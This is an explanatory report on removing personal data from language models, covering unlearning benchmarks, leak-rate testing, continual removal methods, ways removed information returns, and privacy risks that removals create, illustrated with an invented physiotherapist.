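An old address from one web page among billions is much harder to detect. Staufer cites research in which such tests did barely better than chance on large language models, especially with short texts. Shrishak points out that evaluators often treat a success rate of around 50 per cent as proof of deletion, although the test may have done no better on a well-developed model before the deletion. If the AUC for the fictional Paola Ferri's web page was 0.52 before unlearning and 0.51 afterwards, the provider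 still can't tell whether the address is gone, and the model might still give it to anyone who asks.

The test also applies to a particular text rather than to a fact. The model could have learned the address from a different page, and the false fraud conviction has no source text to test.

### The benchmarks that set the pattern

TOFU, the set of questions about fictitious authors described earlier, allows a comparison with a retrained model. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) explains that researchers train a model on all 4,000 questions and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the 200 authors, which means 40, 200 or 400 questions. Fine-tuning a second model without those authors takes little compute, so researchers can compare the first model with it.

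For each question, TOFU computes the ratio of the probability the model gives to wrong answers to the probability it gives to the right one. It then uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether these ratios differ between the unlearned model and the retrained model. The test's p-value is called forget quality. A low value means the models clearly differ, so the unlearning has not reproduced the effect of retraining. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that gradient ascent and other older methods consistently score below 0.1. A separate score covers what the model should keep, including the other fictitious authors, real authors and facts about the world.

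A high forget quality means only that the test detected no clear difference, which is more likely when there are few questions. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. At the usual 5 per cent level, that gap must be about 0.10 to be significant with 400 questions, 0.30 with 40, and 0.43 with the 20 questions about a single author. A removal for one person could therefore fall well short of retraining and still pass.

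RWKU uses real public figures who already appear in models' ordinary training data, which makes it closer to a real request. It tests models with fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and adversarial prompts designed to elicit the information. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that RWKU also includes data for membership inference and for checking the model's other abilities. Yoon and colleagues note that it has no retrained model for comparison, so it measures how well a method suppresses facts and not whether the method has removed the data's influence. Staufer points out that RWKU also covers only famous people and a narrow range of facts.

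MUSE tests the removal of longer texts. One part uses BBC articles published after August 2023, according to *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026). *EvoMU* (2026) describes the other part, in which the model has to forget the Harry Potter books but keep what it learned from a fan wiki about them. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists MUSE's six criteria: recitation of the text, answers to questions about it, privacy leakage, retention of other abilities, performance with larger forget sets, and performance over successive requests. MUSE's creators tested eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion weights.

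To measure privacy leakage, MUSE runs the same membership inference test on the unlearned model and on one retrained without the data, then compares the results. This is better than aiming for a score of 0.5, because the retrained model shows what the test can detect when the data was left out. But Yoon and colleagues point out that for reciting and answering, MUSE simply treats lower ROUGE-L scores as better.

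### What newer tests look for

A model retrained without the data on Paola Ferri, an invented person, can still guess some answers about her, such as her city, so a lower score is not always better. A model that refuses every question about her would score lower but behave less like the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues add that several later studies used TOFU without its retrained model and counted any failure to give the right answer as forgetting, which favours methods that only block answers.

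A model that no longer works can also pass a leak test. In one control experiment, Yu and colleagues added to their model a small module that had never been trained on the people in question. The module disrupted the system so much that 92.8 per cent of queries ended in a formatting error. The leak rate was zero, even though the personal details were still available in the prompt or a database. Testing the model on questions it should still answer would catch this failure.

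K-Bench tests agents, systems in which a model reasons in several steps and uses tools such as search or a database. A query counts as a leak if the personal detail being checked appears in the final answer, the written reasoning, the instructions sent to tools, the results that come back, any retrieved passages, or a summary requested afterwards. In one example, a filter removed a fictional man's date of birth from the final answer, but the date was still in the database result.

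The personal details could be in the weights, the prompt, a collection of documents or a structured database. When they were only in the prompt, documents or database, the TOFU and MUSE tests found nothing, because those tests examine the weights. But the agent built on Llama 3.1 8B leaked the details in 22 per cent of queries when they were in the prompt, 60 per cent when they were in documents and 86 per cent when they were in the database. TOFU and MUSE were designed to test models, so this isn't really a flaw in them. However, a provider that tests only the weights could tell the fictional physiotherapist that the problem was solved when patients could still get her address from another part of the system.

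Yu and colleagues also tried 20 published unlearning methods on details stored in the weights, and none demonstrably removed them. Some left the details easy to extract, some stopped the agent from working properly, and others failed to match a retrained model. Only a method that scrambles the person's name before the model processes it made the model forget selectively. This method suppresses the details rather than removing them, since the weights stay the same. Yu and colleagues adapted the methods to a new setting, so their findings don't refute the methods' original test results.

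Other newer tests try to recover the information indirectly. One of the most revealing is further training, which brought back many of the Enron details in the experiments described earlier. Yoon and colleagues report that quantisation, a routine step that stores the weights less precisely to save memory, can also bring back forgotten information. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* describes another benchmark, which covers 200 famous entities and includes questions that need several steps of reasoning. It also checks that the model retains unrelated facts that have the same answer as a forgotten one. In the invented case, this would mean checking that the model could still name other people who had lived in the same street.

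Another weakness of benchmarks is that most of their facts enter the model through fine-tuning, whereas the text of someone's old web page would normally enter during pretraining. *Forget What Comes Next* addresses this by using a model with 2.7 billion weights whose developers had planted marked examples in its 210 billion tokens of pretraining data. Researchers can therefore test whether unlearning removes individual examples learned during pretraining.

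### When there is no retrained model

For a real request, the provider usually has no retrained model to compare with. Outside auditors can't train one because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, they lack the training data.

Comparing the weights wouldn't prove that the provider left someone's data out either. Shrishak points out that two models can end up with similar weights after training on data that doesn't overlap. Stronger evidence would have to come from records of the training itself, such as the replay log described earlier.

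Without a retrained model, the provider can use other names as a rough standard. In the invented case of Paola Ferri, the score for Via Esempio was 3.0 before the removal. If it fell to about zero, the street would be no more probable after her name than after the scrambled versions, roughly as expected from a model that had never processed her page. A score of −5 would be suspicious, because the street would then be much less probable after her name than after the scrambled versions, as if the model had been trained to suppress it.

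### What 200 clean answers prove

Suppose the provider runs 200 test prompts after a removal and none brings out the address. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of such a result is

(1 − p)²⁰⁰

If a model leaks the information in 1.5 per cent of its responses, there is still about a 5 per cent chance that 200 test prompts will produce no leaks. So after 200 clean prompts, at 95 per cent confidence, the leak rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, or 150 leaks in 10,000 similar queries. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean prompts, so the provider would need about 3,000 prompts without a leak to lower it to 0.1 per cent.

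Whether a leak rate of 1.5 per cent is acceptable depends on how often people ask about the person. If they ask about the invented physiotherapist ten times a month, that rate would mean at most about two leaks a year. For a celebrity they ask about a million times a year, it could mean 15,000. K-Bench's best rating for forgetting allows a leak rate of up to 2 per cent, or four leaks in 200 queries.

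The calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of what users will ask. Two hundred rewordings of one question are not such a sample, so they can give little evidence of whether the model would reveal the address to a user who asks a different question or deliberately tries to extract it.

A test can also miss a leak because of the model's settings. Yu and colleagues, like Staufer and Morehouse, set their models to always choose the most probable next token, which makes results easier to reproduce. Chatbots usually allow some randomness. If the right street has a probability of 0.1 and a refusal 0.9, the test will never produce the street, but one user in ten might see it. Anyone with access to the weights can avoid this problem by calculating the probability of the address directly. A leak that happens three times in 10,000 would then show up as a probability of 0.0003,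 without thousands of test chats. Each calculation covers only one prompt and one way of writing the address, so the provider would still need to try others.

### Who can check

The provider can check the most because it has the weights, can switch search and filters on and off, and can look through the training data if it kept them. But it has an interest in finding that the removal worked.

A requester normally sees only the chatbot's answers. Tools like LMP2 make her tests more systematic, but they send her name and fragments of her details to the company whose model she is testing. The GDPR's right of access lets her ask for more than these answers. CNIL says a provider that finds its model has memorised her data should confirm this and, if she asks for a copy, give her the results of its investigation, including examples of outputs. She may also be able to get extracts from the training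 data, which would help her write better prompts. However, CNIL does not require a provider that cannot identify people in its training data to keep that data just to answer such requests.

A supervisory authority has stronger powers. Article 58 of the GDPR allows it to demand information from a company and obtain access to personal data, premises and equipment. It could therefore ask for the probability the model assigns to the address before and after a removal, or run its own prompts on the model without the filter. Not every regulator gets this access. OpenAI refused to let the Canadian privacy regulators examine its systems.

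Independent researchers can run most of these tests when a company releases its model's weights for download, as Staufer did with all 15 models. They still can't tell whether someone's web page was in the training data unless the company publishes the data too. With a closed model, they can mostly see only the answers that any user would get.

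## What happens as requests, updates and new versions accumulate?

After a provider removes one person's address from a model, it soon has to remove someone else's, and the second removal starts from the already altered model. Researchers call this *continual unlearning*. Most unlearning experiments test a single removal from an unaltered model, so they are a poor guide to how a model would perform after a year of requests.

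### Why many small removals differ from one large one

Each removal tends to make the model slightly worse at other things, and the losses compound. According to *SoK*, the loss is often much greater than 3 per cent per request, and a real service is likely to receive far more than 20 requests. At 3 per cent each, 20 requests would leave the model with 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent, of its original score, and 100 requests would leave it with less than 5 per cent.

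One removal can also affect later ones. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used negative preference optimisation (NPO) with a retain term to make a model forget five groups of fictitious authors from the TOFU benchmark, one group after another. The earlier removals had already made the model partly forget the later groups. Removing those groups at the usual strength was therefore excessive and damaged the model's other abilities.

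To measure this effect, Wuerkaixi and colleagues also removed each group separately from the original model, and adjusted the training so that both procedures were about equally effective at removal. The successive removals did more harm than the separate ones, and the harm grew with each request. The researchers call this cascading degradation.

A little calculus shows how it can happen. When gradient ascent pushes down the score of a word that has probability *p*, the size of the push is proportional to

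1 − *p*

If the model gives a street name a probability of 0.8, the training pushes against it with a strength of 0.2. If earlier removals have already lowered the probability to 0.1, the strength is 0.9, so the training pushes four and a half times as hard on a fact the model has nearly stopped producing. Wuerkaixi and colleagues proved, for a much simpler model than a chatbot, that removing one set of data makes the later removal of a related set change the weights more.

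The effect was milder when the texts alternated between two unrelated sources, BBC news and Harry Potter books. Privacy requests are likely to be a hard case because so many concern the same kinds of content: a name, an address or an accusation.

A later removal might also undo an earlier one. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, point out that every input passes through the whole network, so a new update can change the model's answers about people whose information was already removed. The retain term could also restore removed information. Suppose a provider has removed the old address of Paola Ferri, the invented physiotherapist, and next removes information about a colleague of hers. If the retain set for the second removal includes a history of their clinic that mentions Ferri's old address, that removal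 would teach the model the address again.

The evidence is better for the accumulated damage than for this kind of reversal. Belieni and colleagues tested their models after each request on everything removed so far, and the average amount the models revealed mostly fell as requests accumulated. But an average could hide one person's address coming back, and some models revealed less only because they had stopped working properly.

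The table shows how well Llama-3.2-1B kept its other abilities in these tests, where each request covered two fictitious authors. The original model scored 0.599.

| Method | After 1 request | After 3 requests | After 5 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.524 | 0.288 | 0.159 |
| Gradient ascent with COP | 0.526 | 0.493 | 0.461 |
| NPO | 0.584 | 0.535 | 0.496 |
| NPO with COP | 0.575 | 0.560 | 0.532 |
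| "I don't know" training | 0.562 | 0.040 | 0.037 |
| "I don't know" training with COP | 0.499 | 0.483 | 0.465 |

The researchers propose continual orthogonal projection (COP) as a remedy. After each request, the software records the main patterns of internal activity that the forget set produces in each layer. During later requests, it removes the part of each update that would change how the layer responds to those patterns. The first removal damages the model about as much as it would without COP, but damage from later removals builds up far more slowly.

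However, COP eventually runs out of directions to reserve. In these tests, each request could reserve up to 256 per layer. A layer with 2,048 inputs has only 2,048 independent directions, so eight requests could reserve them all and leave the layer impossible to change. The researchers tested only five requests and did not check whether further training would bring the facts back.

### The MUSE test of 2024

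*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) included an early test of successive requests. It divided 3.3 million tokens of BBC news into four parts and removed them one after another, using gradient ascent, NPO, and versions of both with a retain term. General ability tended to fall significantly as the requests added up. Even a single removal with gradient ascent or NPO, without a retain term, reduced the model's score on the news it should have kept from 55.2 to zero.

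The retain data may explain much of this. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) repeated the test with a larger collection of pretraining text in the retain term, and both NPO and a new method preserved general ability well across all four removals. The comparison is not exact, because MUSE did not specify when to stop training on each part.

In experiments on a small benchmark, the retain set also shrinks with every request. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) gives this as one reason each step is harder than the last. The shrinkage matters when a benchmark starts with only 200 authors, but a provider with billions of web pages is unlikely to run short of retain data.

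### FIT and 300 successive requests

Four or five requests are very few for a public chatbot. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested 300 in *FIT to Forget*. They had GPT-4o write 600 fictional items, split equally between personal information, imitation copyrighted works and harmful content such as rumours. They trained five models (Yi-6B, Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B) on all 600 items, then removed 300 of the items one at a time.

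With plain gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, a single removal did little harm. When requests came one after another, the model's accuracy collapsed within 25 requests, on the items it should have kept as well as on those it should have forgotten.

The proposed method, FIT, has three parts. The first is a filter that keeps the model from repeatedly unlearning the same ordinary words. If 300 requests all contain "lives at", repeated unlearning could make that phrase almost impossible for the model to produce. FIT splits each request into chunks and compares their meaning with that of earlier requests. It unlearns any chunk that doesn't resemble an earlier request. If a chunk does resemble one, FIT calculates the model's loss on the current request with and without that chunk, and skips the chunk only if the difference is small.

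This filter could mistakenly leave someone's information in the model, since "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" look much alike. Xu and colleagues therefore included people with the same name but different details. GPT-4o rated the sensitivity of the filtered text at 1.5 to 2.0 out of 5 on average, which is fairly reassuring. For the invented Paola Ferri, though, the average matters less than whether the filter skips the one chunk that contains her house number.

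The second part of FIT chooses a different unlearning method for each request. It measures how strongly the model's loss reacts to small changes in the request's numerical representation:

importance = |gradient of the loss with respect to the input representation|

A low-importance request gets an aggressive treatment, such as training on random answers. A medium-importance request gets negative preference optimization (NPO), and a high-importance request gets NPO with a penalty for changing the model's answers on retained text.

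The third part limits how much of the model changes. FIT switches off one layer at a time, measures how much the loss on the request changes, then updates only the quarter of the layers with the largest effect.

To score the results, the researchers compared each model with one trained only on the retained items:

score = max(0, 1 − |F/F₀ − 1|)

Here F combines the model's accuracy, its word overlap with the right answers and the probability it gives them, and F₀ is the same figure for the comparison model. If the comparison model gets an F₀ of 0.4 by guessing, models with an F of 0.3 or 0.5 both score 0.75. A model that has stopped working therefore can't get a high score for forgetting.

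The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. Each pair shows the score on forgotten items, then the score on retained items. The last column is the percentage of school mathematics problems solved at the end.

| Method | 60 requests | 180 requests | 300 requests | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
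| NPO | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 50.8 |
| NPO with a retain penalty | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 53.0 |
| ALKN | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 57.1 |
| O³ | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.63 | not tested |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 57.0 |

Wuerkaixi and colleagues developed ALKN to counter cascading degradation. It subtracts a small set of weight changes for each request, and subtracts less strongly for facts that have already been partly removed from the model. O³ leaves the base model unchanged and puts all the removals into an added module, which a detector switches on for relevant questions.

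FIT's advantage appears only after many requests. After 120, ALKN and O³ both scored higher, but their scores kept falling while FIT's levelled off. Choosing the method for each request contributed most to FIT's results. Without it, FIT's final scores dropped to 0.14 and 0.07, and the model solved only 14 per cent of the mathematics problems. Leaving out the filter lowered the final scores much less, to 0.66 and 0.63.

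After 300 requests, FIT almost matched the comparison model on Llama-2-7b-chat, scoring 0.94 and 0.98. On Qwen3-14B it scored 0.89 and 0.78, but the model's mathematics score fell from 84.8 to 74.3 per cent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost about 11 percentage points in mathematics. A commercial provider would probably not accept such a loss for 300 removals, and the hypothetical provider in the earlier example receives 500 requests every month.

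Rankings of methods also vary between studies. ALKN's developers reported that it kept over 95 per cent of a model's general ability, and it held up fairly well through 300 requests in the FIT experiments. But when Belieni and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.2-1B, the model's ability score fell from 0.599 to 0.018 by the third request. The models, data and settings all differed, so a provider would have to test any of these methods on its own model before relying on published results.

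### Adding rules instead of changing weights

*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) avoids cumulative damage by leaving the model's weights unchanged. When a batch of requests arrives, the system groups the examples by topic and has a language model write a short refusal rule for each group. For the invented physiotherapist, a rule might read "The user asks where Paola Ferri, a physiotherapist in Bologna, lives or used to live". The system stores each rule with the group's centroid, an average of the numerical representations of its examples, and can then discard the examples.

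When a user asks a question, the system first measures how close the question is to the stored centroids. If it is far from all of them, the model answers as usual. If it is close, a language model checks whether any of the nearest few rules applies, and the system refuses if one does.

In one test, three successive requests covered 20 fictitious authors from the TOFU benchmark. Llama-3-8B-Instruct then refused 92.5 per cent of the questions about those authors and only 0.6 per cent of those about the other 180. When the questions were in Russian, it refused 94.5 and 4.9 per cent respectively. In a longer test with 20 successive requests, the refusal rate for questions covered by earlier requests hardly changed as new rules were added.

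Pan and Wang also tested rules against dangerous questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept its score of 60.6 per cent on a general exam when the rules worked as a separate filter. Its score fell to 58.4 per cent when the rules were part of its instructions, and to 49.8 per cent with O³.

Most ordinary questions never reach the second check, so the system adds little delay. The system took an average of 45 milliseconds to process a general exam question, compared with 116 to 204 for questions on the dangerous topics. With thousands of requesters, though, more ordinary questions would lie close to some centroid and need the slower second check. Twenty requests are too few to tell how often that would happen.

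Like any filter, ICCU leaves the knowledge in the weights, as Pan and Wang acknowledge. It also checks the question rather than the answer. If a patient asked only who the invented Paola Ferri was, a rule about her address might not apply, and the model could still mention the false fraud conviction in its answer.

Rules have practical advantages over changes to the weights. Their order makes no difference, and the provider can delete one if it granted a request by mistake. They are also plain text, so the provider can reuse them with its next model, which it can't do with changes to the old model's weights.

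### One by one, in batches, or from scratch

A provider that does change the weights can reduce the damage by making fewer updates. The hypothetical provider that accepts 500 requests a month would make 6,000 updates a year if it handled them one by one. Even if each update removed only 0.1 per cent of the model's remaining ability, 0.25 per cent of the original ability would be left at the end of the year. If the provider instead made one update a month, and each removed 3 per cent, 69 per cent would be left. These rates are invented, and real losses need not compound so regularly, but the number of updates can make a large difference.

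*SoK* mentions another option, which is to unlearn everything requested so far in a single operation each time. The provider would start from the original weights every month, so the model would only have the damage from one operation. But the work would grow quickly, from 500 people in the first month to 1,000 in the second and 6,000 in the twelfth. Over the year, that adds up to 39,000 individual removals instead of 6,000.

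The provider would also have to keep everyone's forget set for as long as it used the model. Lee and colleagues found that, even with a single removal, general ability fell as they enlarged the forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens.

Batches make individual failures easier to miss. If a monthly batch succeeds for 99 per cent of 500 people, the overall result looks excellent, but the model can still reveal five people's information. The provider therefore has to test for each person separately. If it starts again from the original weights each month, it also has to repeat the tests for everyone whose information it removed before, because the result is a new model.

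Full retraining removes all the accumulated damage. Until the next full training run, a provider could use filters or refusal rules and change the current weights only when a filter isn't enough, such as when it distributes the model for download. This would keep the number of weight updates small, but most of the information would stay in the current model until it is replaced.

### How removed information comes back

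Nobody has to attack a model for removed information to return. Ordinary maintenance can be enough.

Providers keep fine-tuning their models after release, to improve their tone or to correct flagged answers. In the Enron experiments described earlier, a little further training undid most of the effect of gradient ascent and NPO. Fine-tuning on related material could also bring back removed information, even if the material doesn't contain it. For example, training on texts about clinics in Bologna might make the model more likely to give the old address of the invented Paola Ferri again.

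Xu and colleagues tested FIT against milder further training. They trained the unlearned Llama-3-8B on retained items, unrelated text, or a mixture of the two, but never on the forgotten items. After training on the mixture, the model unlearned with FIT stayed closer to the comparison model on the forgotten items than models unlearned with any other method. After training on retained items or unrelated text alone, FIT was competitive but not always best. FIT is therefore a partial defence, and a provider would still have to repeat its tests after every round of fine-tuning.

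Quantisation, the compression step mentioned earlier, can also reverse a removal, because it rounds the weights. A four-bit version allows only 16 values for each weight within a block. Suppose these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.28, both numbers round to 0.3 and the change disappears. If this happened to every weight that unlearning changed, the compressed model would be identical to a compressed copy of the original, and the address would be back. A larger change, such as from 0.32 to 0.21, would survive because 0.21 rounds to 0.2.

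Small changes to the weights do the least harm to the model's other abilities, but they are also the easiest to lose when compression rounds the weights. Xu and colleagues found that FIT kept the best forgetting score of the methods they tested after four-bit compression. Gradient ascent stayed near zero, but only because the model had already collapsed. If a provider offers a compressed version, for example to run on phones, it needs to test that version as well as the original.

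A new base model also brings back removed information, because it starts from random weights, learns from a fresh crawl of the web, and retains none of the unlearning done on its predecessor. The provider has to exclude the requester's pages from the training data again. Excluding a list of web addresses is not enough, because someone may have copied the invented physiotherapist's old page to another site.

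The made-up conviction could even enter a later model's training data. If a patient posted the chatbot's answer on a public forum before the provider removed the claim, the next crawl might collect the post. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Models in the dark* that providers also reuse some model outputs for training, which could have the same effect without a forum post. There appear to be no published measurements of how often removed information returns in a new base model.

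Finally, the system may find the information outside the model, most obviously through web search. In their survey of unlearning, Xu and colleagues also list document collections, caches and the long-term memory of chatbots and agents. A cache might still hold an answer from before the removal, and the patient's own chatbot might have stored a note about where his physiotherapist used to live. Xu and colleagues therefore count a removal as successful only if it still passes the tests after later updates and conversations, and for as long as the request is meant to last.

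### Models that no removal reaches

A provider can retest the models it runs, but other companies may have built their own models on the same weights, and the provider may not know they exist. Graßhoff and colleagues call such descendants "models in the dark".

A company might create a descendant by downloading a model and fine-tuning it on the company's customer service records, or by merging it with another model. It might also use *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The smaller model has none of the original weights, but it can learn an address or a false accusation if either appears in those answers. Each descendant can then be used to create others.

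Companies typically know only their immediate suppliers and customers, so it is hard for a requester to know whom to ask. Suppose someone finds their old address in a chatbot run by a chain of clinics. The chain rents the chatbot from a software firm, which fine-tuned a model it had downloaded from someone else. If the chain blocks the address, the software firm's other customers can still get it. If the original developer removes the address from its model, the chain's chatbot doesn't change, because the software firm downloaded its copy earlier.

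What the original developer has to do depends on how it distributes the model. Graßhoff and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- If the developer only offers the model as a service, it can update its own copy.
- If it supplies the model to particular companies, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell them about an erasure or a correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It may also have to send them an updated model.
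- If it makes the model public, Article 17(2) requires reasonable steps to inform others about an erasure, given the available technology and the cost. The GDPR has no comparable duty for corrections.

The last situation is the hardest. Meta's Llama models have had more than a billion downloads, and informing everyone who has a copy is nearly impossible. Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism like the one in ordinary software. But a model with eight billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, so sending a new version to 10,000 companies every month would mean transferring 160 terabytes each time.

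An update would not fix models already derived from the old version. A company that had fine-tuned the old version would have to repeat its training on the new one and check that everything still worked, and it has little reason to do that just to remove a stranger's old address. The more models that have contributed to a derived model, the harder it is to tell which update it needs.

### What the provider has to write down

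To reapply a removal to a new version, the provider needs more than a name on a list. The survey by Xu and colleagues describes a request in terms of its target, who authorised it, how precise it is, which parts of the system it covers and how long it should last. Combined with the techniques described so far, this suggests a record for each request with the following contents:

- the exact information to remove, with other spellings of the name, and enough detail to tell the requester from her namesakes
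- what the system should still be able to give out, such as the clinic's address
- who approved the request, on what grounds, and when to review it
- where the information seems to have come from: training text, invention by the model, or a page that the system looked up
- the documents to leave out of future training, and a way of recognising copies of them
- the forget set and retain set, if the provider changed the weights, along with the method, its settings and the version it started from
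- any filter entries, refusal rules and blocked search results, and the products in which they are active
- the caches, document collections and stored memories that the provider has cleared
- the test prompts, with the results before and after the removal for every version, including compressed ones
- the companies that received an affected model, and whether they have installed an update

In the hypothetical case of Paola Ferri, the provider needs separate records for her address and the fraud conviction, because only the address appears in a document it can exclude from later training.

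The amount of testing grows with the number of requests. With 200 prompts for each of 6,000 requests, testing each new version requires 1.2 million answers. At 100 answers a second, this takes less than three and a half hours, which is feasible for a large company. Checking doubtful answers by hand would take much longer.

Some unlearning methods reduce the amount of personal data that the provider has to keep. COP stores only directions in the model's internal activity, and ICCU stores rules and centroids. But COP's directions work for only one model, so the provider can't reuse them for the next one. ICCU's rules often still contain personal data, because a useful rule about a person usually has to name her.

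## Can a removal harm the requester or other people?

Anyone with access to the versions of a system from before and after a removal can compare them, which may reveal who asked for the removal or the removed information itself. Removing one person's data can also expose someone else's, make answers about other people worse, or hide something the public has good reason to know.

### Comparing a model before and after

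Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about Paola Ferri, the invented physiotherapist, in March and gets her old address. In April the chatbot refuses to answer the same question. He can guess that she objected, and he still has the address. More systematic comparisons of the model before and after a removal can reveal the information even when neither version states it outright.

*Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2019) examined how much more two snapshots of a language model reveal than one. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to deletion, using classifiers that give each category a probability. For one classifier, ordinary membership inference on the original version did little better than guessing, with an AUC close to 0.5. Comparing the original with a version retrained without the record raised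 the AUC to 0.89. One record among many has little visible effect on a model, but here it was the only difference between the two versions' training data. If the model concerned a disease, identifying a deleted patient record could reveal that the patient had the disease.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested whether an attacker could recover removed text by using the versions of a language model from before and after the removal. They fine-tuned models on a dataset, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data, which is exact unlearning with respect to the fine-tuning data. The simulated attacker had both versions, including the probabilities they gave to each word, and already knew part of each removed text. For the invented medical notes, the known part might be a patient's name and date of birth. The table shows how often the attacker recovered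 the rest exactly.

| Data and model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| BBC news, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Fictitious authors, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Fictitious authors, Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Medical notes | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The new version revealed almost nothing by itself, so the removal protected people from anyone who had only that version. Someone with the old version could already extract some of the texts, and the removal helped them extract more. This is mainly a risk for models that people can download or services that reveal probabilities, since an ordinary chatbot user sees only words. The models had also trained on the removed texts two or three times shortly before the test, so an address from one old web page would probably be harder to extract.

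*Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) points out that people who ask for a removal have usually had access to the model both before and after it, and comparing the two versions can help them infer whose data remains. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Chen and colleagues found only a small effect on the remaining records, with AUCs below 0.6. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, report that an existing test correctly identified 72.3 per cent of the remaining images in one dataset before a removal and 83.4 per cent after full retraining. But these figures cover only images that were in the training data, so they don't show whether the test also wrongly identified more images that weren't.

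### When a refusal gives someone away

A blocklist can reveal a removal even to someone who has no old version of the model. If a chatbot describes every physiotherapist at a clinic except one, the gap suggests that she objected. This is why CNIL warns that a filter can make membership inference easier. One advantage of the general rules CNIL prefers is that withholding every private person's home address, for example, reveals nothing about any one of them.

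A refusal reveals less about whether someone is on the blocklist if the chatbot often refuses for other reasons. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is on the list, and the chatbot refuses to discuss all of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million people, it refuses to discuss 100 who are on the list and 9,999 who are not, so only about 1 per cent of the people it refuses to discuss are on the list. But if blocked names trigger their own error message, a single question reveals that someone is on it.

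Users found ChatGPT's blocked names this way in 2024, although they could only guess who had objected. They could also get the blocked answers through OpenAI's API, which didn't have the filter.

An obvious block on answers about the hypothetical physiotherapist could harm her. A patient who had already read the false claim that she was convicted of fraud might take the chatbot's sudden refusal to discuss her as confirmation.

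### Privacy ripple effects

A removal can also expose people who never objected, even to someone who has only the new version of the model. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into encyclopedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on the result. They gave the model 25,000 short snippets of web text to continue and recorded every inserted address it produced.

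Next they deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the same prompts. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but the new model output others that the previous one had not. The prompts stopped producing new addresses after four rounds of deletion and retraining, though different prompts might still have found some. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

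Any two training runs differ a little, so new addresses might have appeared even without a deletion. To check, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models on the unchanged data. In all five comparisons, the models trained after a deletion revealed more distinct addresses.

They suggest that the newly exposed addresses were already close to being memorised. These addresses were about as predictable to the original model as the ones it gave out, and more predictable than those that no model ever produced. A simplified example shows how deletion could expose another address. Suppose that after a certain prompt the model gives one person's address a probability of 0.5 and another's 0.3. The model always picks the most likely continuation, so only the first address appears. If retraining eliminates it and the other probabilities grow in proportion, the second address rises to 0.6 and appears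 instead.

If a provider handles requests one at a time, each release could expose someone new, who would have to discover the problem, object and wait for a removal that might then expose another person. Batching requests would reduce the number of releases, but the random deletions show that removing many people at once can also expose others. It would be better to remove the same kind of detail about everyone from the training data, and to test whether each new version reveals details about people who have not objected.

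Adding training data can also expose personal information. When Borkar and colleagues retrained a model with ten times as many addresses, it output up to 7.5 times as many of the original ones. In another experiment, continued training on text with similar names caused the model to output addresses from its earlier training that it had not output before. The researchers found 177 such cases, and all but 10 disappeared when they removed the overlapping text. Fine-tuning a model on corrections about someone named Paola might therefore cause it to output another Paola's details.

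These experiments tested only email addresses and used only retraining to remove them. Approximate unlearning may have different side effects. In the Enron tests described earlier, gradient ascent had the opposite effect and suppressed details that nobody had asked to remove.

### Who bears the cost

Removal may work less well for people whose details are unusual. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, took Enron emails that contained phone numbers and changed only the area code, to the rarest one in the collection. They made similar changes in two other datasets. They then unlearned the original or altered texts and used membership inference to measure

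leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

Leakage was at least 20 per cent higher for rare details in most combinations of six unlearning methods, two models and three datasets. If the retrained model's AUC is 0.50 and the unlearned model's is 0.55, leakage is 0.10. A 20 per cent relative increase would raise it to 0.12, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.56 for the unlearned model. The difference is modest, but a standard test would probably miss it because it picks emails at random. The rarest area code appeared only once in the collection, compared with 135,307 times for Houston's.

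"Minority" here means anything rare in the data. It could be an ethnic group, but also a village or an uncommon surname.

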